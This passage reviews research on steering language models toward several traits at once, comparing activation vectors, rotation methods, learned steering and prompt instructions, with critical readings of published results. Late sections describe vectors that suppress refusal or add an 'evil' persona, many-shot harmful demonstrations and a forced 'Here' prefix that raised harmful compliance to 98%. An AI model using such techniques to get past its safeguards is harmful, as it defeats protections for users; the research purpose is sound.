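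When trait directions overlap, setting traits one after another reliably hits only the last target, because each adjustment also shifts the traits already set. For example, if the warmth and sycophancy directions have a cosine of 0.8 and both readings start at 0, setting warmth to 1 also raises the sycophancy reading to 0.8. Setting sycophancy to −1 then requires subtracting 1.8 units of its direction, which lowers the warmth reading from 1 to −0.44.

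The third change addresses this by writing activations as combinations of the steering vectors. With the invented vectors (2, 1) for warmth and (1, 2) for sycophancy, an activation of (4, 5) is 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2), so its new coordinates are 1 and 2. Ogasawara and colleagues call this orthogonalization because the two vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the new coordinates. Any part of the activation outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

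This change of coordinates does nothing for a developer who keeps adding. Raising the first coordinate from 1 to 1.5 and converting back gives (5, 5.5), exactly what comes from adding half of (2, 1) to (4, 5). In general, if the columns of V are the steering vectors and the coordinates change by Δz, the activation changes by

h′ − h = VΔz

which is plain addition with strengths Δz. The effect matrix therefore stays the same. Nor does a fixed coordinate mean a fixed reading. In the example, the sycophancy coordinate stays at 2, but the reading along the sycophancy direction rises by 0.89.

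The new coordinates make a difference only when the method sets them to desired values. If z is the list of current coordinates and z\* the list of desired ones, the method adds V(z\* − z) to the activation. This corrects both traits in one step, so neither correction undoes the other and the order no longer matters. The method uses the same number of instruments as before, but the size of each edit now depends on the activation.

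Ogasawara and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of overlapping traits, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They held one trait's strength at −1 or +1 and measured how far the other trait's score moved as its own strength went from −1 to +1. Each cell below gives the result with the held trait at −1, then at +1. The scales differ between columns.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | Llama 2 7B, written replies | Qwen3 8B, multiple choice |
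|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.55 / 1.79 | 1.95 / 2.79 | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| Setting one trait, then the other | 3.22 / 3.04 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| Setting both in the new coordinates | 3.22 / 3.51 | 2.24 / 3.29 | 0.69 / 0.38 |

On multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, nearly all the improvement came from setting rather than from the new coordinates. In written replies, setting one trait after the other had almost no effect, and setting both together beat addition by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. On Qwen3, addition did best when the other trait was at +1. Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that their methods mostly carry over to Qwen, but this seems to overstate the results.

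They also measured interference on Llama 2, as the standard deviation of one trait's score while the other's strength varied. For overlapping traits, it averaged 1.51 when they added the vectors. When they set the traits in sequence, it was 0.98 for the first trait and 0.36 for the last, an average of 0.67. In the new coordinates it was 0.83 for both traits, which is more even than setting them in sequence but higher on average.

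#### The test with warmth and sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy and increase warmth at the same time in Llama 2 7B. The scores appear to be the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the answer showing the trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy vector alone, at −1 | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth vector alone, at +1 | 84.5 | 66.0 |
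| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, "orthogonal" addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The two single-vector rows form a small effect matrix. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowers warmth by 35 points, while adding the warmth vector raises it by only 4.5. If the effects simply added up, the combination would have a warmth score of 31, and plain addition gave 30, so there is little sign that the vectors interfere with each other. The warmth vector is just a weak instrument, and offsetting a 35-point loss would take a strength of nearly 8, when the usable range ends at 1. Within that range, and assuming that effects are proportional to strength, a developer could lower sycophancy by about 5.5 points without losing any warmth.

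The two new methods recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per trait, so a gain this large is probably not due to chance. The difference between 42 and 43 would be only two questions. But both methods left the model at least 18.5 points less warm than it was without steering, so a developer who wanted a warmer assistant would have done better not to steer it.

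The row for "orthogonal" addition is puzzling, because adding in the new coordinates is the same as plain addition. Ogasawara and colleagues give no formula for this variant, but in an appendix they describe removing the sycophancy trait from warmth. This suggests that they instead subtracted the warmth vector's overlap with the sycophancy vector. With a cosine of 0.8, that would turn the warmth direction w into w − 0.8s, where s is the sycophancy direction. Plain addition with different strengths would produce the same edit, because w − 0.8s is still a combination of w and s. The 12-point gain might therefore mean only that −1 and +1 were poor strengths for plain addition.

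Setting has its own drawback, which these tests would not detect. It gives every token the same reading, so it reduces warmth wherever the model would have been warmer than the target. A therapy assistant, for example, may need more warmth in one sentence than in the next.

### One rotation for several traits

ORBIT, a method by Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates activations instead of adding vectors to them. Rotation keeps an activation's length the same, which they think is why ORBIT can steer at every layer without degrading the text.

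The preparation needs no training. For each trait, the method computes the usual difference of means and a second direction, along which the differences between paired examples vary most once their mean is removed. It then finds perpendicular axes for the space these directions span. For two traits, this space usually has four dimensions.

While the model writes, ORBIT does the following to each new token. It takes the token's reading for every trait, u · h, and sets a gate:

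g = max(0, −u · h)

A token's gate for a trait is 0 if the token already points toward the trait, and equals the size of the token's negative reading if it points away. The method multiplies each trait direction by its gate and adds the results to get a target direction. It then rotates the part of the activation in the shared space to point in that direction, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose two traits have perpendicular directions and a token's readings are −3 and −4. The gates are 3 and 4, the target direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the part to rotate has length 5. After the rotation, the readings are 3 and 4. Now suppose the readings start at −3 and +4. Only the first gate is open, and in the published pseudocode the readings become 5 and 0, so the method removes the second trait, which needed no correction. Elsewhere, Ghasemi and colleagues describe restricting the rotation to the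 active trait's plane, which would leave the second reading at 4.

ORBIT lets the operator choose whether each trait should go up or down, but not set a strength for each one. The only continuous control is an optional "boost" for the whole combination, which adds a gated push toward the traits after the rotation. For a developer with exact targets, this is worse than addition because two traits must share that control. ORBIT is meant to raise or lower traits as far as the text allows, and it has no setting for keeping a trait where it is.

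Ghasemi and colleagues tested it on five tones, such as casual and concise, and five deeper traits, namely deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy. They ran every combination of one, two and three. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 10. These are the average scores for Llama 3.2 3B, with a second measure, the geometric gain, in parentheses:

| What they steered | Unsteered | Addition | ORBIT |
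|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.80 | 5.75 (+2.52) | 6.11 (+2.76) |
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 (+0.44) | 5.94 (+0.81) |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 (−0.13) | 5.79 (+0.02) |
| One trait | 1.43 | 2.69 (+2.30) | 3.99 (+4.36) |
| Two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 (+0.49) | 4.03 (+2.32) |
| Three traits | 1.92 | 2.33 (+0.11) | 3.75 (+0.99) |

With two or three traits, ORBIT led clearly on every model. A second judge model from another company rescored one of those models and ranked the methods in the same order. ORBIT's lead was small for tones, and on the two larger models addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT for three tones.

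The scores are comparable only within a row. Every tone appears in the same number of pairs, so the unsteered average should be the same for pairs as for single tones, but it rises from 3.80 to 5.06. Presumably the judge scores tones differently when it rates several at once.

The geometric gain is meant to catch methods that raise one trait at another's expense. If Δ₁ to Δₖ are the changes in the k traits, then

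gain = ± (|Δ₁| × … × |Δₖ|)^(1/k)

with a plus sign only if every trait improved. Changes of +4 and +1 give a gain of +2, and changes of +4 and −1 give −2. ORBIT's average gain was positive in all 18 combinations of model, test and number of traits. Addition's was negative in three, each time with three tones.

The measure gives odd results when a change is near zero. Changes of +4 and −0.1 give −0.63, while +1 and −0.1 give −0.32, so a larger improvement in the first trait lowers the result. The reported values are also wrong, or at least come from a different average. With one trait, the gain should equal the rise in score, which is 2.56 for ORBIT, but the table has 4.36.

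A positive average doesn't mean that every trait improved, although Ghasemi and colleagues interpret it that way. They also report the change in whichever trait did worst. For ORBIT on Llama 3.2 3B, this was +2.89 with one tone, +0.29 with two and −0.99 with three. With three tones, the worst one typically lost about a point, as it did under addition. Some of these combinations are hard to satisfy at all, because an expert answer with advanced vocabulary and references is rarely concise.

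It is also unclear how much the rotation itself contributes. For pairs of traits on Qwen2.5 7B, the unsteered score was about 1.7. Rotation alone raised it to 2.43, and adding the boost raised it to 3.51. More than half of the gain came from the boost, a form of addition that acts only where a gate is open. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57 out of 100.

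To test whether the shared space mattered, Ghasemi and colleagues also rotated toward each trait separately and merged the results in simpler ways. They aimed to raise both empathy and sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 6.75 and 1.94 unsteered. ORBIT reached 8.75 and 3.44. The simpler methods never got sycophancy above 2.00, which they count as a failure. But one of those methods raised empathy to 7.56 with sycophancy at 2.00, which is close to what a developer who wants warmth without sycophancy would want, although the gain is small.

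ORBIT can also push two traits in opposite directions. In one test it raised the casual tone from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert tone from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell by ten points. Casual replies tend not to sound expert, so this pair was probably easy. Raising empathy while lowering sycophancy would be a harder test.

### Combinations learned by training

K-Steering, the method of Oozeer and colleagues, replaces the steering vectors with a classifier. They train a small neural network to recognize from an activation which of several tones or debating styles a reply has. For each label, the network outputs a score. To steer, they compute how the scores change with the activation and take a step that raises the scores of the wanted labels and lowers those of the unwanted ones:

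h′ = h − a∇L(h)

L is the average score of the unwanted labels minus the average score of the wanted ones, and ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest. Because the network is nonlinear, this direction depends on the activation. If the network were linear, the direction would be the same for every activation, and K-Steering would reduce to adding a fixed vector. But for any one activation, the step is an equal-weight average of one direction per label, with a single overall strength. Overlapping labels can therefore interfere much as they do under vector addition, unless the operator takes several smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time.

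Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a second classifier of the same design, which read the activations in the model's last layer. On OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised the average probability of the target tones by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three. Averaged steering vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. K-Steering is built to raise a classifier's scores, so it isn't surprising that it does well on a similar classifier. A judge model also compared the written replies in 15 cases, chosen from the combinations where the two methods differed most. It agreed with the classifier in 10 of them, but with three labels it agreed in only 2 of 5.

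K-Steering barely worked when Ghasemi and colleagues tested it, but their tests are weak evidence of how well it can work. On Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 1.87 for two traits, against 1.76 with no steering. They gave the classifier half as many hidden units as Oozeer and colleagues had used and trained it for 5 passes over the data instead of 30. They also capped the steering strength at 32, while the original search typically went up to 1,024. On Qwen2.5 7B, neither the trait scores nor the coherence changed much, as one would expect if the strength was too low.

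MAT-Steer (2025) keeps one vector per trait but learns the vectors and their gates together. Each gate sets how strongly its vector acts on each token, so the instrument's effect depends on context. For example, a vector against toxicity can have little or no effect on harmless sentences. During training, one penalty discourages overlap between the vectors and another keeps the edits sparse. The learned vectors may have more independent effects than difference-of-means vectors, though making vectors orthogonal does not by itself guarantee that.

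MSRS, the method in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), gives each trait several directions of its own and adds a block of directions that all traits share. A learned function of the activation sets the strength of each block. Results got worse when the shared block was removed, and also when it was made too large, because the total number of directions was fixed and a larger shared block left fewer for each trait. Each trait's own directions could supply independent effects that one vector per trait would miss, but they don't count as separate instruments because the learned function controls them and the operator doesn't.

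Ghasemi and colleagues compared both methods with ORBIT on Llama 3 8B. The aim was to make replies more helpful, more coherent and less wordy, and a judge scored each quality from 0 to 4:

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Wordiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

Neither learned method improved anything here, and MAT-Steer made replies wordier when it was supposed to shorten them. The training data may explain this. MAT-Steer and MSRS learned from replies that people had rated, and in such data the more helpful replies may well be longer. ORBIT's vectors came from prompts that asked directly for each quality or its opposite. MAT-Steer did better in its developers' own tests, for which Ogasawara and colleagues cite gains of 8.5 to 12 percentage points on bias, toxicity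 and truthfulness, similar to the 6 to 15.5 points of their own method. However, they could not reproduce MAT-Steer's data split, and their unsteered model already gave 89% non-toxic answers, against 48% in the MAT-Steer tests, so the two sets of gains are hardly comparable.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) modifies the input instead of the activations. The method trains one artificial token for each behavior, so that placing the token in the prompt has the same effect as a written instruction. It then freezes these tokens and trains an "and" token that joins two behaviors. The "and" token also worked for behaviors and combinations not in its training, and for larger models, training on pairs was enough to handle longer combinations. The behaviors tested were ones that a program can check, so it is uncertain whether these results would extend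 to warmth or sycophancy.

Each behavior token is a new instrument that the operator can only switch on or off. The "and" token is present whenever two behaviors are, so it is not an extra instrument in the same sense. It changes how the behaviors combine, so their joint effect need not be the sum of their separate effects. The tokens steered better than written instructions, and using tokens and instructions together worked better still.

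## Prompts as instruments

A developer who can't edit a model's activations can still write any number of instructions, but instructions that change the replies in the same way count as one instrument. This may be true of "be warm", "be kind" and "sound caring". An instruction's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. For example, "Correct the user's mistakes" will probably change the replies less in a prompt that already asks for strict accuracy.

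An instruction is also either present or absent, while a steering vector's strength can be varied continuously. Five instructions give 32 combinations, or 326 prompts if their order matters, and those prompts can produce at most 326 different average outcomes. Order is worth checking, and *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* did so by testing every order of the two or three requested behaviors and recording how much accuracy differed between orders.

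Suppose a developer has two instructions and measures these scores, which are invented:

| Instructions in the prompt | Warmth | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| "Be warm" | 62 | 48 |
| "Correct the user's mistakes" | 46 | 25 |
| Both | 56 | 30 |

Used alone, the first instruction changes warmth by 12 points and sycophancy by 8, and the second changes them by −4 and −15. These effects are independent, so the matrix has rank 2. Solving the equations for a 10-point gain in warmth with no change in sycophancy gives a weight of 1.01 for the first instruction and 0.54 for the second. An instruction can only be included or left out, and none of the four possible prompts hits the target. Using both instructions satisfies a ceiling on sycophancy, but gains only 6 points of warmth.

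The developer could reword the second instruction as "correct serious mistakes", but this would be a new instruction with unknown effects. The developer could also include the correction instruction in only 44% of conversations and "be warm" in all of them. On average, warmth would then rise by 9.3 points and sycophancy would stay the same. But more than half of the patients would be talking to an assistant 8 points more sycophantic than before.

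### Estimating a prompt effect matrix

The simplest way to estimate the matrix is to switch on one instruction at a time, but this misses interactions. In the example, adding up the separate effects gives a warmth of 58 and a sycophancy of 33, but the prompt with both instructions scores 56 and 30. A full factorial experiment runs every combination of instructions. The effect of an instruction is the average score with it on minus the average score with it off. By this measure, "be warm" adds 11 points of warmth and 6.5 of sycophancy. These averages are more useful than the separate effects if the other instruction will sometimes be present. The factorial design also uses every reply in every estimate.

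*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a design with three factors (output format, persona and urgency) at three levels each, which makes 27 combinations. It measures the interaction as

I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

where Y is the score with all three constraints, Y₀ is the baseline, and each Δ is the effect of one factor measured alone. For the two instructions above, the same subtraction gives −2 for warmth and −3 for sycophancy. The paper calls I a three-way interaction, but it also includes any clash between just two of the factors. A developer who wants to know which instructions clash has to look at the pairs as well.

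Each added instruction doubles the number of possible combinations, but testing half of them can be enough. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this design for five on/off choices in training small language models, and it works equally well for five instructions. The developer codes each instruction as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, then tests the 16 combinations whose five values multiply to +1, which are the prompts with one, three or all five instructions. The results give estimates of the overall average, the five single effects and the ten pairwise interactions. Each pairwise estimate also includes any joint effect of the other three instructions, so the developer has to assume that such effects are small. The prompt with no instructions isn't among the 16 and needs a separate run.

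An instruction also makes the prompt longer, which may itself change the replies. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) addresses this in an experiment on the roles that a prompt assigns to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The experiment treated prompt length and the precision of the role description as separate factors, to distinguish their effects from those of the roles. The model gave eight replies to each prompt. The experiment subtracted a penalty for tokens from the quality score, which combines two targets into one. An effect matrix would need separate rows for quality and length.

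An instruction's effect can also depend on its wording and position. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) estimated the effect of single adjectives in a prompt, and repeated the estimate with another adjective always present. It also compared three placements: before the question, after it, and inside a description of an expert for the model to imitate. A developer could run the same checks before relying on a column of the matrix, because moving an instruction to another part of the prompt may change its column.

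### Four attributes at once

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of prompts on several simultaneous targets in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They computed all four scores with fixed formulas, so no judge model could introduce a halo effect. They scaled each score from 0 to 1 across the range of ordinary texts, which for reading difficulty runs from a US school grade of 2.8 to one of 12.9.

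The experiment used 64 texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television synopses, with 32 goals for each text, or 2,048 in all. Each goal required changing three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keeping the fourth fixed. A typical prompt was an instruction to make a text longer, more formal and less diverse in its language, with "slightly" added for small changes and "much" for large ones. Unusual combinations, such as more formal but shorter, appeared as often as common ones.

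The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested scores and the scores of the rewritten text. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the direction of the request and a part at right angles to it. If z₀, z\* and ẑ are the scores of the original, the goal and the rewrite, then

miscalibration = (part of z\* − ẑ along the request) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

side effects = (part of z\* − ẑ at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

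taking the size of each part. Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more reading difficulty and no change in formality, and the model raises both by 0.3. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the model fell a quarter short. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71, because the text moved as far sideways as it moved forward.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs with random scores. An error of 0.452 in reading difficulty alone would be more than four school grades. GPT-4.1 had a slightly lower steering error, 0.429. Llama 3.3 70B's median side-effect score of 0.718 was the lowest of any model given a single attempt, but at least half of its rewrites still moved farther off the requested direction than along it. Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount, with miscalibration falling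 from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but their side-effect scores were nearly as high as those of smaller models.

Some of the side effects resemble the coupling between warmth and sycophancy. When users asked Llama 3.3 70B only for harder text, it also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when users asked for reading difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when they asked for opposite directions. The two could in principle change separately, because reading difficulty depends on word and sentence length, while the formality score depends on the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

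Chang and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 8B to change only what was requested, even if the result sounded unnatural. Side effects fell a little with some prompts but stayed high, and the requested changes became less accurate. Removing the instruction and adding specific editing advice lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction may partly make the model's changes smaller. If it shrank every change equally, the side-effect score would stay the same, since it is a ratio. The main comparison of models seems to have included this instruction already, so the figure of 0.718 is probably not due to its absence.

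All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the far stronger models of late 2026, so the exact error rates may well be out of date. Larger models improved mainly in miscalibration, which is some reason to expect side effects to last longer, but this finding comes from only a few model families.

### Reach and aim

A model can miss a goal because it cannot write a suitable text, or because the prompt does not elicit one that it can write. To separate these explanations, Chang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same prompt several times and kept the rewrite with the smallest steering error. With four attempts, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt, and the side-effect score fell to 0.673. The small model could therefore write texts closer to the goal than its typical reply, so part of the failure was that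 the prompt did not reliably elicit them.

Sampling is an inefficient way to correct aim. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts must have left it at about 0.25 or more. The remaining error could be because some goals are unreachable. Chang and colleagues assumed that every goal was feasible but did not check that a suitable text exists for every combination of four scores. The method also needs a score for every target before the user sees a reply. That is easy for word counts and harder for sycophancy, where choosing the best of 128 replies would also favor replies the judge had overrated.

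Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested how well people could steer a model toward outputs they knew it could produce. They sampled an output from a model, showed it to people, and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it. People did poorly with both language models and image generators. For image models, Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a different way of steering, which more than doubled users' improvement.

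Reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, also helped with text. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce the steering error, using only reading difficulty and formality as targets. These are the averages on new texts:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
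| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

One attempt by the trained model beat 128 attempts by the original, but side effects did not fall. The paper's text reports a drop from 0.147 to 0.121, but in its table 0.121 is the figure for the 128 attempts. The original model had an unfair advantage on side effects because it returned the text unchanged for 13% of the prompts, and copying has no side effects. The bottom two rows show the results of leaving a target out of the reward. Training on side effects alone nearly eliminated them but made the requested changes much less accurate.

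Chang and colleagues also report that training closed the gap in side-effect scores between requests to move the two attributes together and requests to move them apart. The gap closed mainly because the score for moving them together got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for moving them apart fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

One rewrite, meant to make a text more formal but easier to read, shows how training can help a model hit its targets. Both models used longer words, and each extra syllable per word raises the reading grade by 11.8. The original model went from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word and kept its sentences long, so the text became about seven grades harder. The trained model went to only 1.4 syllables, which adds 3.5 grades, and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which subtracts 3.9. Shortening sentences gave the trained model a second way to change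 the reading grade, which it used to cancel the side effect of longer words, much as a developer would subtract the sycophancy vector to offset the warmth vector.

### Reachable and controllable sets

Researchers began applying control theory to prompts in 2023. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) asked whether suitable prompts can bring a chatbot to any state. It concluded that they can with near certainty, if only meaningful text counts and the model is well trained. It also pointed out that an attacker could steer the chatbot in the same way. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defined the reachable set as all the outputs that some control text can make the model produce. In tests on Wikipedia passages, ten or fewer added tokens could make the model produce the true next token more than 97% of the time. Even outputs that were improbable without the added text could sometimes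 be reached.

These results concern whether a suitable prompt exists, not how a developer can find one. Getting a model to produce one particular next token is also much easier than getting a whole reply to meet five requirements.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what a chosen set of prompts can achieve. It treats a conversation as a control process in which the user's messages are the inputs and a score of the model's reply is the output. An outcome is reachable from one opening of a conversation if some sequence of messages leads to it. The system is controllable over a set of outcomes if all of them are reachable from every opening. In practice, the paper requires this for a large share of openings, such as 90%. It also accepts near misses, because a countable set of prompts cannot hit every value on a continuous scale.

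The reachable set is unknown, so they estimate it by sampling. Suppose an outcome turns up in at least a share p of conversations. The chance that m conversations all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any that are this common is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and the theorem also requires m to be at least N. The bound makes no assumptions about how the model works. For a formality score in ten bins, with p at 0.05 and δ at 0.001, it requires 180 conversations from one opening. A second theorem gives the number of openings. To cover 90% of them, with 5% for each of its two error limits, it requires 57. That makes 10,260 conversations for one target, at an overall confidence of about 90%.

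The bound becomes impractical with several targets. Five targets with ten bins each have 100,000 combinations, and the theorem requires at least that many conversations from every opening. The threshold p would also have to shrink, since no more than 20 combinations can each make up 5% of the outcomes. Cheng and colleagues note that targets that move together produce fewer combinations in practice, and suggest coarse categories such as safe and unsafe. A developer with five ceilings could sort replies into acceptable and unacceptable.

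In the main text experiment, the user asked for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user told the model the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Economists call the ability to hit a target over several steps dynamic controllability. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot.

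Other tasks gave different results. Gemma 3 did very well at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a given length, but image generators did worse. The best one had a median error of about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20, and none could reliably control color saturation.

A model can pass the test without giving users what they ask for. If it answered every request for formal text with informal text, and the reverse, it could still cover the whole range. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the request and the result. For Qwen3 with five examples, the median distance was only 0.09. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by about 0.25 after one turn, compared with an average of 0.33 for random scores. Coverage improved with model size up to 14 billion parameters, but the match to the request leveled off at a smaller size.

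Failing GenCtrl's test does not prove that no prompt can produce an outcome. The guarantee holds only for the distribution of prompts that the experimenter samples, so an "unreachable" outcome is one that those prompts rarely or never produced. Another wording might reach it, so the theories from 2023 could be right that a suitable prompt exists even where the test fails.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

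Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a prompt can almost never reproduce a steered activation. If prompts could always do so, steering vectors would only be a convenient substitute for them. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves an activation away from its point, and the chance that it lands exactly on another one is zero.

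Developers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the model's parameters. For common designs, this function is smooth enough that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the function isn't zero. The result covers difference-of-means vectors built from at least two examples on each side. Even a vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token will almost surely fail to match at the next. "Almost surely" refers to the random parameters that the model had before training.

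Experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer illustrated the theorem, using vectors that suppress refusal or add an evil persona. For each position in a prompt, a search tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that reproduced the activation. The search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. Taking the nearest token each time mostly gave back the original prompt, which the model answered as it would without steering.

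The theorem rules out only exact matches. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 will almost surely not be on any list fixed in advance, but a long list can contain a number very close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave close matches to future work. The proof also does not cover the limited precision with which computers store activations, though the researchers' tests on a model with heavily rounded parameters gave the same result.

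More importantly for a developer, different activations can produce the same behavior. A model that always picks the likeliest next token will pick the same one for a whole region of activations. As Mishra and colleagues added more demonstrations of harmful answers to the prompt, up to 64, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply with harmful requests, as it did under steering, but its activations moved farther from the steered ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, forcing replies to begin with "Here" raised compliance from 40% to 98%, and steering raised it to 100%.

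The claim in the paper's figure caption that no real prompt produces the steered behavior therefore goes beyond what the proof establishes. The paper's practical advice is sounder. Breaking a model's safeguards with a steering vector does not show that a user could break them with text alone. One version of Llama 3 8B, trained to resist attacks on its activations, complied with no harmful requests under the "Here" attack and with 91% under steering. Steering was therefore the stronger of these two instruments on this model, though another prompt might work.

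The effect matrix contains changes in behavior, not in activations, so the theorem has no bearing on its rank.

### Comparing prompts with steering vectors

Prompts and vectors may often act on the same internal quantity. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, while also steering it toward or away from that persona. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their formula is

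log(p / (1 − p)) = ka + b + cNʳ

where a is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other four numbers are fitted. The left side is called the log-odds. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. Examples and steering therefore add up on this scale, and more of one can replace some of the other. Near a probability of one half, a small change in either can flip the model's typical answer.

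The formula may explain why, in the corrigibility test on Llama 2, a system prompt and a vector together raised the score by less than the sum of their separate gains. In log-odds, the separate gains are 1.04 and 1.30. Adding both to the starting value of 0.28 gives 2.63, or a probability of 0.93, the same as the measured result. When a score is a probability, measuring changes in log-odds may therefore give a developer a more reliable effect matrix.

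Bigelow and colleagues measured only one target, so they could find at most one independent effect. Their result does not show whether a prompt and a vector that are interchangeable for warmth would also be interchangeable for sycophancy.

There is some reason to think that prompts and steering vectors would differ. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally at every token. They then trained a method that imitates prompts by choosing a strength for each token. With coherence matched to that of prompted text, ordinary difference-of-means vectors scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for expressing three unwanted traits, while prompts scored 72 to 96. The trained method, applied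 at every layer, scored 84 to 96 and beat prompts on all three models.

They also combined prompts with a version of their method that acts at one layer. The task was to follow formatting instructions, one at a time. Each cell in the first three columns of figures is the percentage of instructions that the model followed:

| Model | Prompt | Trained steering | Both | Coherence, prompt → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
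| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | 94.8 → 94.6 |

The combination did best on every model but reduced coherence somewhat. Adding the gains in log-odds predicts 95% to 99%, so the additive rule fails here. This could be because the figures average over twelve kinds of instruction, and a model may be unable to follow some of them with either method.

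Broader comparisons on single targets mostly favor prompts. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompts had a combined score of about 3.0 at every level of detail in the requested behavior. The best activation method averaged 2.4 for personality and 2.3 for language features, and activation methods matched or beat prompts only for the broadest requests. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is taken into account. The exceptions include sycophancy and hallucination, which vectors increased more than prompts did in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, but a developer would usually want to reduce both. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that prompts and vectors both had less effect in some settings, such as customer service.

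There is less evidence on hitting several targets at once. The fairest test by Kang and colleagues combined a language target with a conciseness target, and instructions of one short sentence per goal generally beat vectors. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* points out that most earlier studies of combined steering never compared their methods with plain instructions. It reports that ordinary steering vectors on their own do much worse than instructions on constraints that a program can check, such as length or format. None of these experiments used a prompt and a vector together to control warmth and sycophancy.

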